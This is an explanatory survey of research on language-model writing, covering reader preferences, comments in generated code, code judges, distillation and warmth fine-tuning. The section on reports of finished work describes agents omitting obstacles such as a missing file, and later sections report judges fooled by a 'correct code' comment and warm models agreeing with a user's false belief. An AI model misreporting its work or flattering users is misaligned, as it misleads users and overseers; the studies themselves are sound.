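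These results may not apply to other kinds of writing, or even to other languages. In a small follow-up with two books and five readers, Ferstler and colleagues tested translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. Readers chose the human version in 103 of 111 comparisons. One Polish reader was certain which version was the machine's after reading about a tenth of the text.

### How the choice of readers changes the result

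Combining the votes of general readers and writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with prompted models would produce a score that doesn't describe either group's taste very well. If a leaderboard collected one vote on writing quality from each reader, the 516 general readers would outnumber the 28 writers, and the models would win with about 56% of the vote. If the two groups had equal weight, the models would lose with about 42%.

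Counting majority verdicts instead of individual votes makes a preference look stronger, because it discards the dissenting votes. For each pair of texts, Chakrabarty and Dhillon took the majority verdict of three experts and of five lay readers. The expert majority preferred the human text in 82.7% of the pairs that set it against text from prompted models, but individual experts chose it only about 73% of the time.

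The Bradley–Terry model, which the Arena uses, gives each model a single strength for all voters, so it treats a near-even result the same whether every voter is undecided or two groups have firm and opposite views. Correcting for style doesn't solve this, since the correction estimates an average effect. If half the voters like long sentences and the other half dislike them just as strongly, the coefficient for sentence length will be close to zero, even though sentence length matters to every voter.

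In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined why annotators disagree in datasets of human preferences and traced most cases to causes such as vague tasks or the style of the answers. A request for "a speech about gratitude", for instance, doesn't specify whether the speech should be funny, so two annotators can read it differently and both judge well. Reward models are commonly built on the assumption that such disagreement is random noise.

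Reporting results separately for each kind of reader and genre would avoid these problems, but each result would rest on fewer votes. For the fine-tuned models, the plausible range for the 28 writers' preference is about 52% to 63%, compared with 68% to 72% for the 516 general readers. Trained writers also cost more. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid them $75 for every ten judgments of quality and paid general readers about $15 an hour.

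## Comments in generated code

Programs also contain prose, in the form of comments. The computer skips these when it runs a program, but a comment that a language model writes at the top of a function can affect the code it writes below. This is because the model produces a program one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

Answer A in the leap-year example may be a case of this. Its comment states that leap years occur every four years, and the next line checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The finished program doesn't show whether the comment led to the wrong code or the same misconception produced both.

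### How much models comment

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, compared 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming contest problems. They ran 14 of the models themselves and took the others' programs from a public leaderboard. For each model, they measured pass@1 and the share of output tokens in comments.

The amount of commenting was a poor predictor of accuracy. Comments made up 0.1% of the output of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which solved 81.0% of the problems, and 71.4% of the output of the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 81.5%. Among the 16 models that solved at least 80%, comments made up less than 2% of the output for four models and more than 30% for five.

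There is a hint in the full list that stronger models devote more of their output to comments. Comments made up more than 28% of the output of seven of the 16 strongest models, while none of the 16 weakest exceeded 22%. However, all seven came from OpenAI or Google, and several were versions or settings of the same model, so the pattern may be specific to those two companies. Many of the strongest models also work through a problem before writing the program, so they may not need comments to do that.

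Pan and colleagues also checked whether each model commented more on the problems it solved than on the ones it failed. For a typical model, the rank correlation between comment share and success was −0.05, close to zero. They conclude that a model's commenting habits look the same whether it succeeds or fails. This is too strong for some models, because the correlation was above 0.2 in absolute value for 22% of them and reached 0.53 for one.

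### Comments that give reasons

Programmers generally value comments that explain why a line of code is there over comments that restate it, since anyone who can read the code can already see what it does. For example, "sort the list" only repeats the line below it, while "sort the list so that duplicates end up next to each other" gives the reason for sorting.

To find out whether better models explain more, Pan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classify every comment line from 13 models. They grouped the results into reasons, descriptions and everything else. They also labeled 100 snippets by hand and found good agreement on which comments gave reasons, with a kappa of 0.74.

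Models whose comments gave more reasons tended to score higher. The rank correlation with pass@1 was 0.61 for reasons and −0.20 for descriptions. If there were no real relationship, a correlation as strong as 0.61 would occur about 2.7% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the researchers tested three categories, which made a chance finding more likely, so they lowered the threshold to 1.67%. By that standard, the correlation was not significant.

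They found no reliable relationship, but rightly do not conclude that none exists. Thirteen models are too few to rule one out, and models of similar ability differed widely in how often their comments gave reasons. Reasons made up 41% of GPT-5.4-Nano's comment lines and 18% of Qwen3-235B's, although both models solved about 60% of the problems. Even a reliable correlation would not show that giving reasons improves the code, since a more capable model may have better reasons to give.

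### Adding a stronger model's comments

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing the comments while keeping the model and the problem the same. Pan and colleagues asked three strong models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to begin each solution with 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining their approach. They discarded the code and put the comments at the start of a weaker model's answer, which the weaker model then continued as if it had written the comments itself.

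The four weaker models were Gemma-4-E4B-IT, Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder-8B and CodeGeeX4-9B. Pairing them with the strong models gave 12 pairs. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points, from the weaker model's score on the same problems without the added text.

| Text added before the weaker model's code | Average change in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Comments from a solution that passed the tests | +17.2 |
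| The same comments with the lines in random order | +11.7 |
| Comments from a solution that failed the tests | +0.1 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 |
| Comments written for a different problem | −20.8 |

Comments from correct solutions helped in all 12 pairs. Shuffling the comment lines removed only about a third of the gain, so the weaker models seem to have used each line mostly as a separate hint instead of following a step-by-step argument.

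In one problem, a program must count the different words someone might have meant to type if they held down a key for too long at most once. If the screen shows "aabbb", the intended word could be "aabbb", "abbb", "aabb" or "aab", so the answer is 4. On its own, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the groups of repeated letters, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. Gemini wrote comments explaining that each group of length L adds L − 1 possibilities to the word as typed, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Given these comments, Qwen3-8B wrote a correct program.

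Off-topic comments lowered scores most on easy problems, which the weaker models could often have solved without help. When Qwen3-8B was given comments that Gemini had written for other problems, its score fell by 52 points on easy problems and by 14.5 on hard ones. Off-topic comments also lowered scores slightly more than random text did. This suggests that the models were following the comments, since coherent advice is easier to follow than random text, even when it is about the wrong problem.

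### Corrupting one step

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that comments from failed solutions make a poor comparison with comments from correct ones. A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, almost none of which the weaker models could solve anyway. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved under 3% of the problems that Gemini had failed, so bad advice could hardly lower its score. Comments from failed solutions may also sound more hesitant.

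The researchers therefore introduced errors into correct comments. For each of the 757 problems that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had solved, they had the same model change one essential point in its comments, such as the name of the algorithm or a key condition. The new version kept the same number of lines and confident tone, and on average only 2.3 of about 10 lines changed. They checked 50 of the corrupted versions by hand.

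| Weaker model | pass@1, no added comments | pass@1, correct comments | pass@1, one step corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |

Qwen3-8B solved about 406 of the 757 problems (53.6%) without added comments, 536 with the correct comments and 365 with the corrupted ones. (Over the whole benchmark, it solved 39.2% without added comments.) The correct comments raised its score on the 757 problems by 17.2 percentage points. Corrupting a single step lowered that score by 22.6 points, to below its level without added comments. With the corrupted comments, the other three models scored close to their baselines.

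The reverse test kept the content of the comments and changed their style. Pan and colleagues had a model rewrite Gemini's correct comments in four ways and gave the results to Qwen3-8B and Seed-Coder-8B. Rewording the comments lowered both scores by 1 point, which could be chance. Adding phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" made no clear difference. Cutting the comments to roughly half their length had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B and raised Seed-Coder-8B's score by 3.4 points. Only making the comments vaguer did clear harm: replacing specific algorithms and conditions with general descriptions, without adding anything false, lowered the scores by 7.0 and 5.3 points.

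The content of the comments affected these models far more than their style did. By contrast, people in Steyvers and colleagues' study became more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, whether or not the answer was right.

In contest problems, one idea often decides whether a solution works, so the researchers repeated the test on 130 Java tasks and 61 C# tasks from RepoClassBench, which asks for a whole class (a self-contained unit of a larger program) that has to work inside a real project. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the comments. In Java, across all four weaker models, correct comments turned 41 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Off-topic comments turned 18 failures into successes and 65 successes into failures. In C#, off-topic comments also clearly hurt performance, but correct comments did not clearly help any model. The effect therefore extends beyond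 contest problems, though the evidence that correct comments help is weaker outside them.

The experiment is also limited because the useful comments came from a model that had already solved the problem. It shows that a weak model can use a correct plan, but not how often models come up with such plans in their own comments.

### Asking a model to comment more

If correct comments help, asking a model to write them might be a simple remedy. Pan and colleagues tried nine instructions on 14 models, including the four weaker ones from the first experiment. Some instructions asked for detailed comments before every major block of code, some for reasons, and some for a plan at the top of the program. One told the models to leave out comments.

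The models mostly followed the instructions. Comments normally made up 23% of their code on average, and five of the instructions pushed this above 50%. But among the four weaker models, the only clear improvement was a 4.4-point gain for Qwen3-8B when it was told to write detailed comments. Correct comments from stronger models had raised its score by 18.1 points on average, so the researchers calculate that prompting recovered about 24% of that benefit.

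That comparison slightly understates the relative effect of prompting, because the 18.1-point gain covers only problems that the stronger models had solved, while the 4.4-point gain covers all problems. Over all the problems, the stronger models' comments, right and wrong together, raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15.0 points, and prompting recovered about 29% of that. However, the 4.4-point gain came from the best of nine instructions on the best of four models.

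The likely reason is that an instruction can make a model write down a plan but can't make the plan correct. A model that would wrongly multiply the possibilities will write a comment recommending multiplication. Tests of two more elaborate methods support this explanation. In one method, the model wrote a detailed plan before the code. In the other, it wrote the plan in a separate step and was then given that plan. The researchers tried both on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B, which seemed likely to benefit. The four results ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none was clearly different from zero.

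Some stronger models did gain from the simpler instructions. Asking for reasons clearly helped four of the 14 models, by between 4 and 7 points, and clearly hurt two. The same instruction could also help one model and hurt another. Asking for a plan at the top of the program raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 6.2 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 13.7. GPT-OSS-120B did gain 7.2 points when it had to comment on both what the code did and why. A developer would have to test such an instruction on the particular model.

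### Telling a model not to comment

Suppressing comments can save money because developers pay for every token a model writes. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it shortened the code by about a fifth on average, but it clearly lowered accuracy for four models. The table shows the six models that normally comment the most.

| Model | Normal share of comments | Share when told not to comment | Change in pass@1, points |
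|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 58.6% | 7.3% | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 39.4% | 9.4% | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.7% | 26.6% | −1.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3% | 24.6% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 0.1% | −6.1 |

The four models that lost accuracy had nearly stopped commenting. Qwen3-235B and MiMo-V2-Flash kept their scores, but comments still took up about a quarter of their code. Comments normally made up less than 17% of the other eight models' output, and none of those models clearly lost accuracy.

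This fits the idea that some models do part of their reasoning in comments, as in the earlier example of a model that gets the leap-year rule right only because it first writes a sentence about century years. A user who bans comments to keep such a model's code tidy may get worse code. However, the instruction in this test banned "any explanatory text" as well as comments, so the models may also have dropped useful reasoning that they would have written outside the code. A fairer test would have let them reason in ordinary prose first and banned comments only in the final program. If accuracy then recovered, it would not matter where the models wrote their reasoning, and developers could have code without comments and lose no accuracy.

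### Whether wrong programs have more comments

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that the amount of commenting hardly matters. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024), seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote Python programs for three sets of problems. The incorrect programs generally contained more comments than the correct ones.

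Dou and colleagues suggest two explanations for why models comment some programs more heavily than others. The models may have learned from human code, in which complicated problems come with more comments, or they may add explanations when they are unsure. Heavy commenting would be a warning sign if it came from uncertainty, but otherwise it would show only that the problem was hard, which the reader may already know.

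Difficulty alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It writes two comments in every easy program and eight in every hard one, whether or not the program works. It solves 80 of the easy problems and 20 of the hard ones. The correct programs then contain an average of

(80 × 2 + 20 × 8) / 100 = 3.2 comments

and the incorrect ones contain

(20 × 2 + 80 × 8) / 100 = 6.8 comments.

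The incorrect programs have more than twice as many comments, even though commenting had nothing to do with success on either kind of problem.

Problem difficulty may have affected both the number of comments and the failure rate in Dou and colleagues' data. In the hardest of their three sets, the models solved an average of 44% of the introductory problems and 9% of the competition problems. The reference solutions grew from about 10 lines for introductory problems to 34 for competition problems, and longer programs have more places for comments. The researchers describe no adjustment for difficulty or program length.

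The two studies also measured different things. Dou and colleagues counted comments, whereas Pan and colleagues measured the share of the output that comments took up. If a program doubles in length and has twice as many comments, that share stays the same, so both findings could be true of the same programs.

Difficulty probably explains much of the 2024 result, but the published figures are not enough to show that it explains all of it. A better test would compare one model's correct and incorrect answers to the same problem over many attempts. Pan and colleagues took only one attempt per problem, so their observations cannot provide this comparison either. They came closer when they used instructions to vary the amount of commenting on the same problems. Asking for detailed comments clearly raised four models' scores and clearly lowered two others'. More comments do not seem to make code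 worse in general, though a model might still add extra ones when it is unsure.

### Whether the comments are true

A comment can be wrong because it misdescribes the code below it, or because it accurately describes code that doesn't solve the problem. The comment "check whether the year divides evenly by 4" accurately describes Answer A's last line, but "Leap years occur every four years" is false whatever the code does.

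The best-known errors in generated comments are those that can send a programmer looking for a bug in the wrong place. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) looked for such errors in comments that StarCoder, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote for 180 methods (named pieces of a program that other code can call) from well-known Java projects. They compared the 540 generated comments with the code and the original programmers' comments, and counted a generated comment as inaccurate if any statement in it was false.

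At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, as were a third of GPT-3.5's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. One GPT-3.5 comment stated that a mathematical function would stop with an error if a certain input was zero or negative, but the code given to the model returned a special "not a number" value instead. Other comments mentioned methods that didn't exist or were wrong about code that the model had not seen.

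These models described other people's code, and the researchers had picked methods with long human comments, which gave the models more chances to make mistakes. The rates may not apply to the short comments a model writes in its own code. One person did most of the labeling. A second person independently labeled some of the comments, and the first person's labels matched the pair's final decision 87% of the time.

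### Testing a comment by running the code

Kang and colleagues tried nine existing ways of detecting inaccurate comments automatically, including asking GPT-3.5 whether the comment matched the code. None could reliably tell accurate comments from inaccurate ones, so the researchers turned the comments into tests.

One technique for checking comments gives a language model the comment and the method's name and inputs, but hides the method's body so that the model can't copy the code's behavior. The model lists the behaviors described in the comment in the form "when this happens, the method does that". It then writes three tests for each behavior, and a program runs them on the real code. According to one comment, a method would return an empty value if a column name was unknown. The resulting test failed because the method raised an error instead, so a programmer could see exactly which statement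 in the comment was wrong.

A failed test is not proof, because the model may also write a bad test. Kang and colleagues combine the results using Bayes' rule, which updates the odds that a comment is accurate after each test. Suppose that tests based on accurate comments pass 90% of the time and tests based on inaccurate comments pass 70% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. It takes between four and five passes to make up for one failure. This leads to a simple score:

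score = number of tests passed − w × number of tests failed

Here *w* is the number of passes that one failure outweighs, about 4.4 in this invented example. In the experiments, the score worked best when *w* was above 10. This makes sense because one false statement made a comment count as inaccurate, however many true statements surrounded it.

The method was useful but far from reliable. Given one accurate and one inaccurate GPT-3.5 comment, the score ranked the accurate one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One cut-off would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments, but also 28% of the accurate ones. These results leave out comments that were wrong about a programmer's intentions or about code that didn't exist, which running the method can't easily check.

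The method also assumes that the code is right. According to the docstring in Answer A, the function returns True for leap years, so a model that applies the calendar rules correctly would write a test expecting False for 1900. That test would fail, and the method would count the failure against the docstring although the mistake is in the code. A test based on the false comment, "leap years occur every four years", would expect True for 1900 and pass, because the code contains the same error. When one model writes both the comment and the code, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is correct.

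### Newer figures on accuracy

More recently, Pan and colleagues classified comments into seven categories, including "misleading" for comments that were factually wrong about the code. Across the 13 newer and older models, misleading comments made up between 0% and 0.7% of comment lines.

The 0.7% rate is per line and the one-in-five rate is per comment, so they are not directly comparable. A ten-line comment whose lines each have a 0.7% chance of being misleading has about a 7% chance of containing at least one misleading line. More importantly, the researchers could not confirm that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite detected misleading comments, because their 100 hand-labeled snippets included only about two. They also gave Gemini the program without the problem it was meant to solve, so it could not detect comments that described the wrong task.

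Test failures give another rough indication of how often the strong models' plans were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7's solutions failed the tests on about 15% of the LiveCodeBench problems, Grok 4.1 Fast's on 18% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's on 28%. Many of those programs presumably began with a comment describing an approach that didn't work, though some may have had a correct plan and a mistake in the code. A model can therefore describe its own program accurately on nearly every line and still be confidently wrong about how to solve the problem.

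### Automated judges that believe comments

Developers often have a language model judge code when there are no tests to run. Such a judge should ignore comments when deciding whether a program works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges on programs submitted to beginners' programming contests. For 200 problems in each of five programming languages, they took one correct and one incorrect program and removed all the comments. They then added misleading features that didn't change what the programs did, and asked each judge whether the code was correct.

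The simplest addition was a comment that read "correct code". Another set of comments misdescribed what the program did. The table shows how many Python programs four of the judges accepted as correct. A perfect judge would accept all the correct programs and none of the incorrect ones.

| Judge | Correct programs: no comment | "Correct code" | False description | Incorrect programs: no comment | "Correct code" | False description |
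|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 60.5% | 36.9% | 49.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 68.8% | 36.5% | 48.2% | 23.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 24.5% | 16.5% | 41.9% | 7.0% |

A two-word comment praising the code made every judge more lenient, but not always less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B had been rejecting about half of the correct programs. With the comment, it accepted many of them, and its accuracy on Python rose from 66% to 71%. GPT-4o was already fairly lenient, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 72%. The comment lowers a judge's standard without giving it any information. This is a serious problem when only some programs contain such a comment, because an incorrect program with the comment can then rank above a correct one without it.

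False descriptions, by contrast, made the judges reject more programs of both kinds. The judges had to decide whether the code worked, and the descriptions did not change what it did. A reviewer might still reasonably complain about a false comment, since it could mislead the next programmer.

Comments about the code's author also affected the acceptance rate. Remarks such as "I'm new to coding" lowered it in 95% of the comparisons, while claims that an expert had written the code had a small and inconsistent effect.

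When Moon and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names, such as `total_sum`, with strings of 24 random letters, the judges became more lenient in 80% of the comparisons, although people would presumably find the code harder to read. Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of incorrect Python programs rose from 36.5% to 48.2%, the same increase that the "correct code" comment produced. In a follow-up with names of different lengths, random two-letter names were enough to make the model more lenient, and longer names increased the effect. The researchers suggest that the judges may associate long names with sophistication, but they did not test this.

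Enough padding could also lead a model judge to accept incorrect programs. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight, which made the programs more than five times as long, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of incorrect programs from 36.5% to 53%. Older judges of ordinary prose similarly preferred long answers.

To counter this, Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging a program. This reduced the average effect of the misleading features from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points for incorrect programs, and slightly for correct ones. But the model's accuracy on the original programs fell from 72% to 67%. The model wrote the tests but didn't run them, which would have given results that don't depend on comments or variable names.

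All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but more recent work shows that the problem persists. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added misleading cues to the judge's instructions rather than to the code, such as remarks that favored one of two candidate programs. These raised accuracy when they favored the correct program and lowered it, often by a lot, when they favored the wrong one. A GPT-based judge had its largest drop in accuracy, from 77.5% to 62.5%, when choosing between two sets of unit tests with irrelevant text in the instructions.

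These judges resemble the weaker models in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which followed even incorrect comments. Human readers may be less suggestible, at least about code. In Kaufman and colleagues' study of generated assertions, comments made no clear difference to programmers' accuracy.

### Reports on finished work

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision and then reporting what they did. Like a comment in code, such a report is a description the user can read quickly, often instead of checking the work itself.

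A report can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to combine sales figures from three spreadsheets, and one of the files is missing. The agent adds up the other two and reports that it has prepared the sales summary and checked the totals. Both claims are true, and the report may be clear and brief, but the user will assume the summary is complete. Correcting the report's length, tone or formatting would not reveal the omission.

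OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' safety testing, covers unreported obstacles in a section called "Blocker Deception".

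OpenAI also promotes the new models as needing fewer tokens and writing cleaner code. This does not show that greater concision caused the omissions, because the models differ from their predecessor in many ways, but a model that learns to leave out padding might also leave out bad news.

Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Prompting was much less effective when Pan and colleagues asked weak models to write helpful comments. This may be because a model that can't solve a problem has no correct plan to write down, whereas an agent that has just failed to open a file already has the information its report should contain.

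## Training a model to write differently

An instruction such as "leave out comments" affects how a model writes in one conversation. Training changes the model itself, so it affects every later answer. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example replies in the style they want, making such replies more likely. Two experiments used fine-tuning to change models' style and then measured their reliability. In one, small models learned to imitate ChatGPT's style but did not gain its knowledge. In the other, models trained to use a warmer tone made more mistakes.

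### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small, openly available models on ChatGPT's answers. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this kind of training transfers ability.

Researchers gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

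The imitation was good. The table's last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which are roughly as similar as an imitator's answer could be to ChatGPT's.

| | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
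| Correlation with length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Gudibande and colleagues measured accuracy with HumanEval for coding, MMLU for multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and Natural Questions for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. On every test, training on the general conversations left accuracy about the same or lowered it, and adding more conversations did not help. Starting from a larger model improved accuracy.

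| Score on Natural Questions | No imitation | General conversations | Similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. When a user asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model, like ChatGPT, wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was entirely wrong. The crowd workers often missed such errors, as did those in Wu and Aji's study.

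The last column of the table is an exception. For that test, the larger LLaMA was trained on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the test's style, and its gap with ChatGPT shrank from 11 points to four. Imitation could therefore improve a narrow skill. Gudibande and colleagues argue that matching ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks would require a vastly larger and more varied set of answers, because a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning mainly trains the model to use that knowledge. If the example answers contain facts that the model never learned, fine-tuning may even train it to guess.

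The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn a style without the ability that usually comes with it. It is weaker evidence that changing style is harmless, because both LLaMA models lost accuracy on Natural Questions after training on the general conversations. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data did not match a test of short factual answers. The scoring may have added to the drop, because it required an exact match and a chatty model might put the right answer inside a sentence.

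### Imitating worked reasoning

The ChatGPT conversations contained finished answers but little of the work behind them. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it, and go back if it fails. Training a smaller model on this reasoning, a form of distillation, can transfer much more than writing style.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Its score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics contest, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from five correct answers to 17. On LiveCodeBench, its score rose from 48.9% to 57.0%.

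To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers took 4,618 correct solutions from another reasoning model, damaged them in different ways, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on each damaged set. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with a wrong final answer | 63.1% |
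| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of the reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% |

Removing the verbal mannerisms of reasoning from the training solutions, or including many wrong numbers in them, reduced the gain from training only slightly. Disrupting the order of the steps eliminated the gain. After training on solutions with two-thirds of the steps missing, Qwen used words like "wait" 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much, but scored lower than before. It had learned the style of a careful reasoner, much as the 2023 models had learned ChatGPT's style.

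Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance: Distilled Language Models Reason Via Stylistic Replication*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They built artificial reasoning that copied the structure and vocabulary of successful reasoning, and it worked about as well as the real reasoning. It helped even when they altered it to lead to wrong answers. They attribute much of the gain to "surface-level patterns". Part of the disagreement is over what counts as style. If the structure includes checking a result and abandoning a dead end, then a model that copies it is doing some of the problem-solving, which is more than "style" usually means.

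Both results fit Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning. Qwen presumably already knew the mathematics and learned a more effective way to use it, which takes far less data than learning new facts. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues) reports a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

Researchers still disagree about how deep the improvement goes. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, note that fine-tuned models often fail when a problem is slightly altered, so they may have learned only a format. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compares 14 models and finds that the teacher models' effort grows with a problem's difficulty much as people's does, with a correlation of 0.64. This match breaks down in the student models, which mainly copy the length of the teachers' output.

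Training can almost completely replace a model's writing style. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens before training and 0.27 times afterward. The rate in its 40,000 training examples was 0.23. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that a stronger model's solutions often earn higher quality scores than a small model's own, yet training on them can leave the small model worse at mathematics. The proposed reason is that the unfamiliar style is harder for the small model to learn.

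### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed only the tone of the training examples. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, such as friendliness and trustworthiness. They use sycophancy to mean affirming what a user believes, whether or not it is true.

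The researchers selected 1,617 ShareGPT conversations, balanced across factual, creative, technical and other requests, and had GPT-4o rewrite their 3,667 replies to be warmer. The rewriting instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). GPT-4o had to use caring language, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings, while keeping all facts and technical content, adding no bullet points or emoji, and not making replies much longer. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

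They fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on these conversations. The models' answers became warmer according to an automated measure, which calculates whether a text is more probable after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the answers warmer.

Ibrahim and colleagues then asked the original and warm models the same questions. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked, and humans marked a sample to check its marking. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%.

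| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner put the average effect at 7.4 points after adjusting for the model and the test, or about seven extra wrong answers in every 100. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and their announcement for the Oxford Internet Institute described the warm chatbots as up to 30% less accurate (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). None of the four averages reaches 10 points, so the larger figures probably describe particular models and kinds of question.

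The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also made an emotional remark, and 6.8 points when the question had neither addition. In one example, a user who was feeling down said that the Earth was flat. The original model explained that it is a sphere, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed with the user.

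### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the larger models' errors. These models apparently still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

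Length could also have explained the effect of warmth, since the warm models' answers were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877) and longer answers were slightly more accurate. But adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

For the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to use a cold tone, using the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. If the conversations themselves, or any rewriting and retraining, had caused the errors, the cold models should have become less reliable too.

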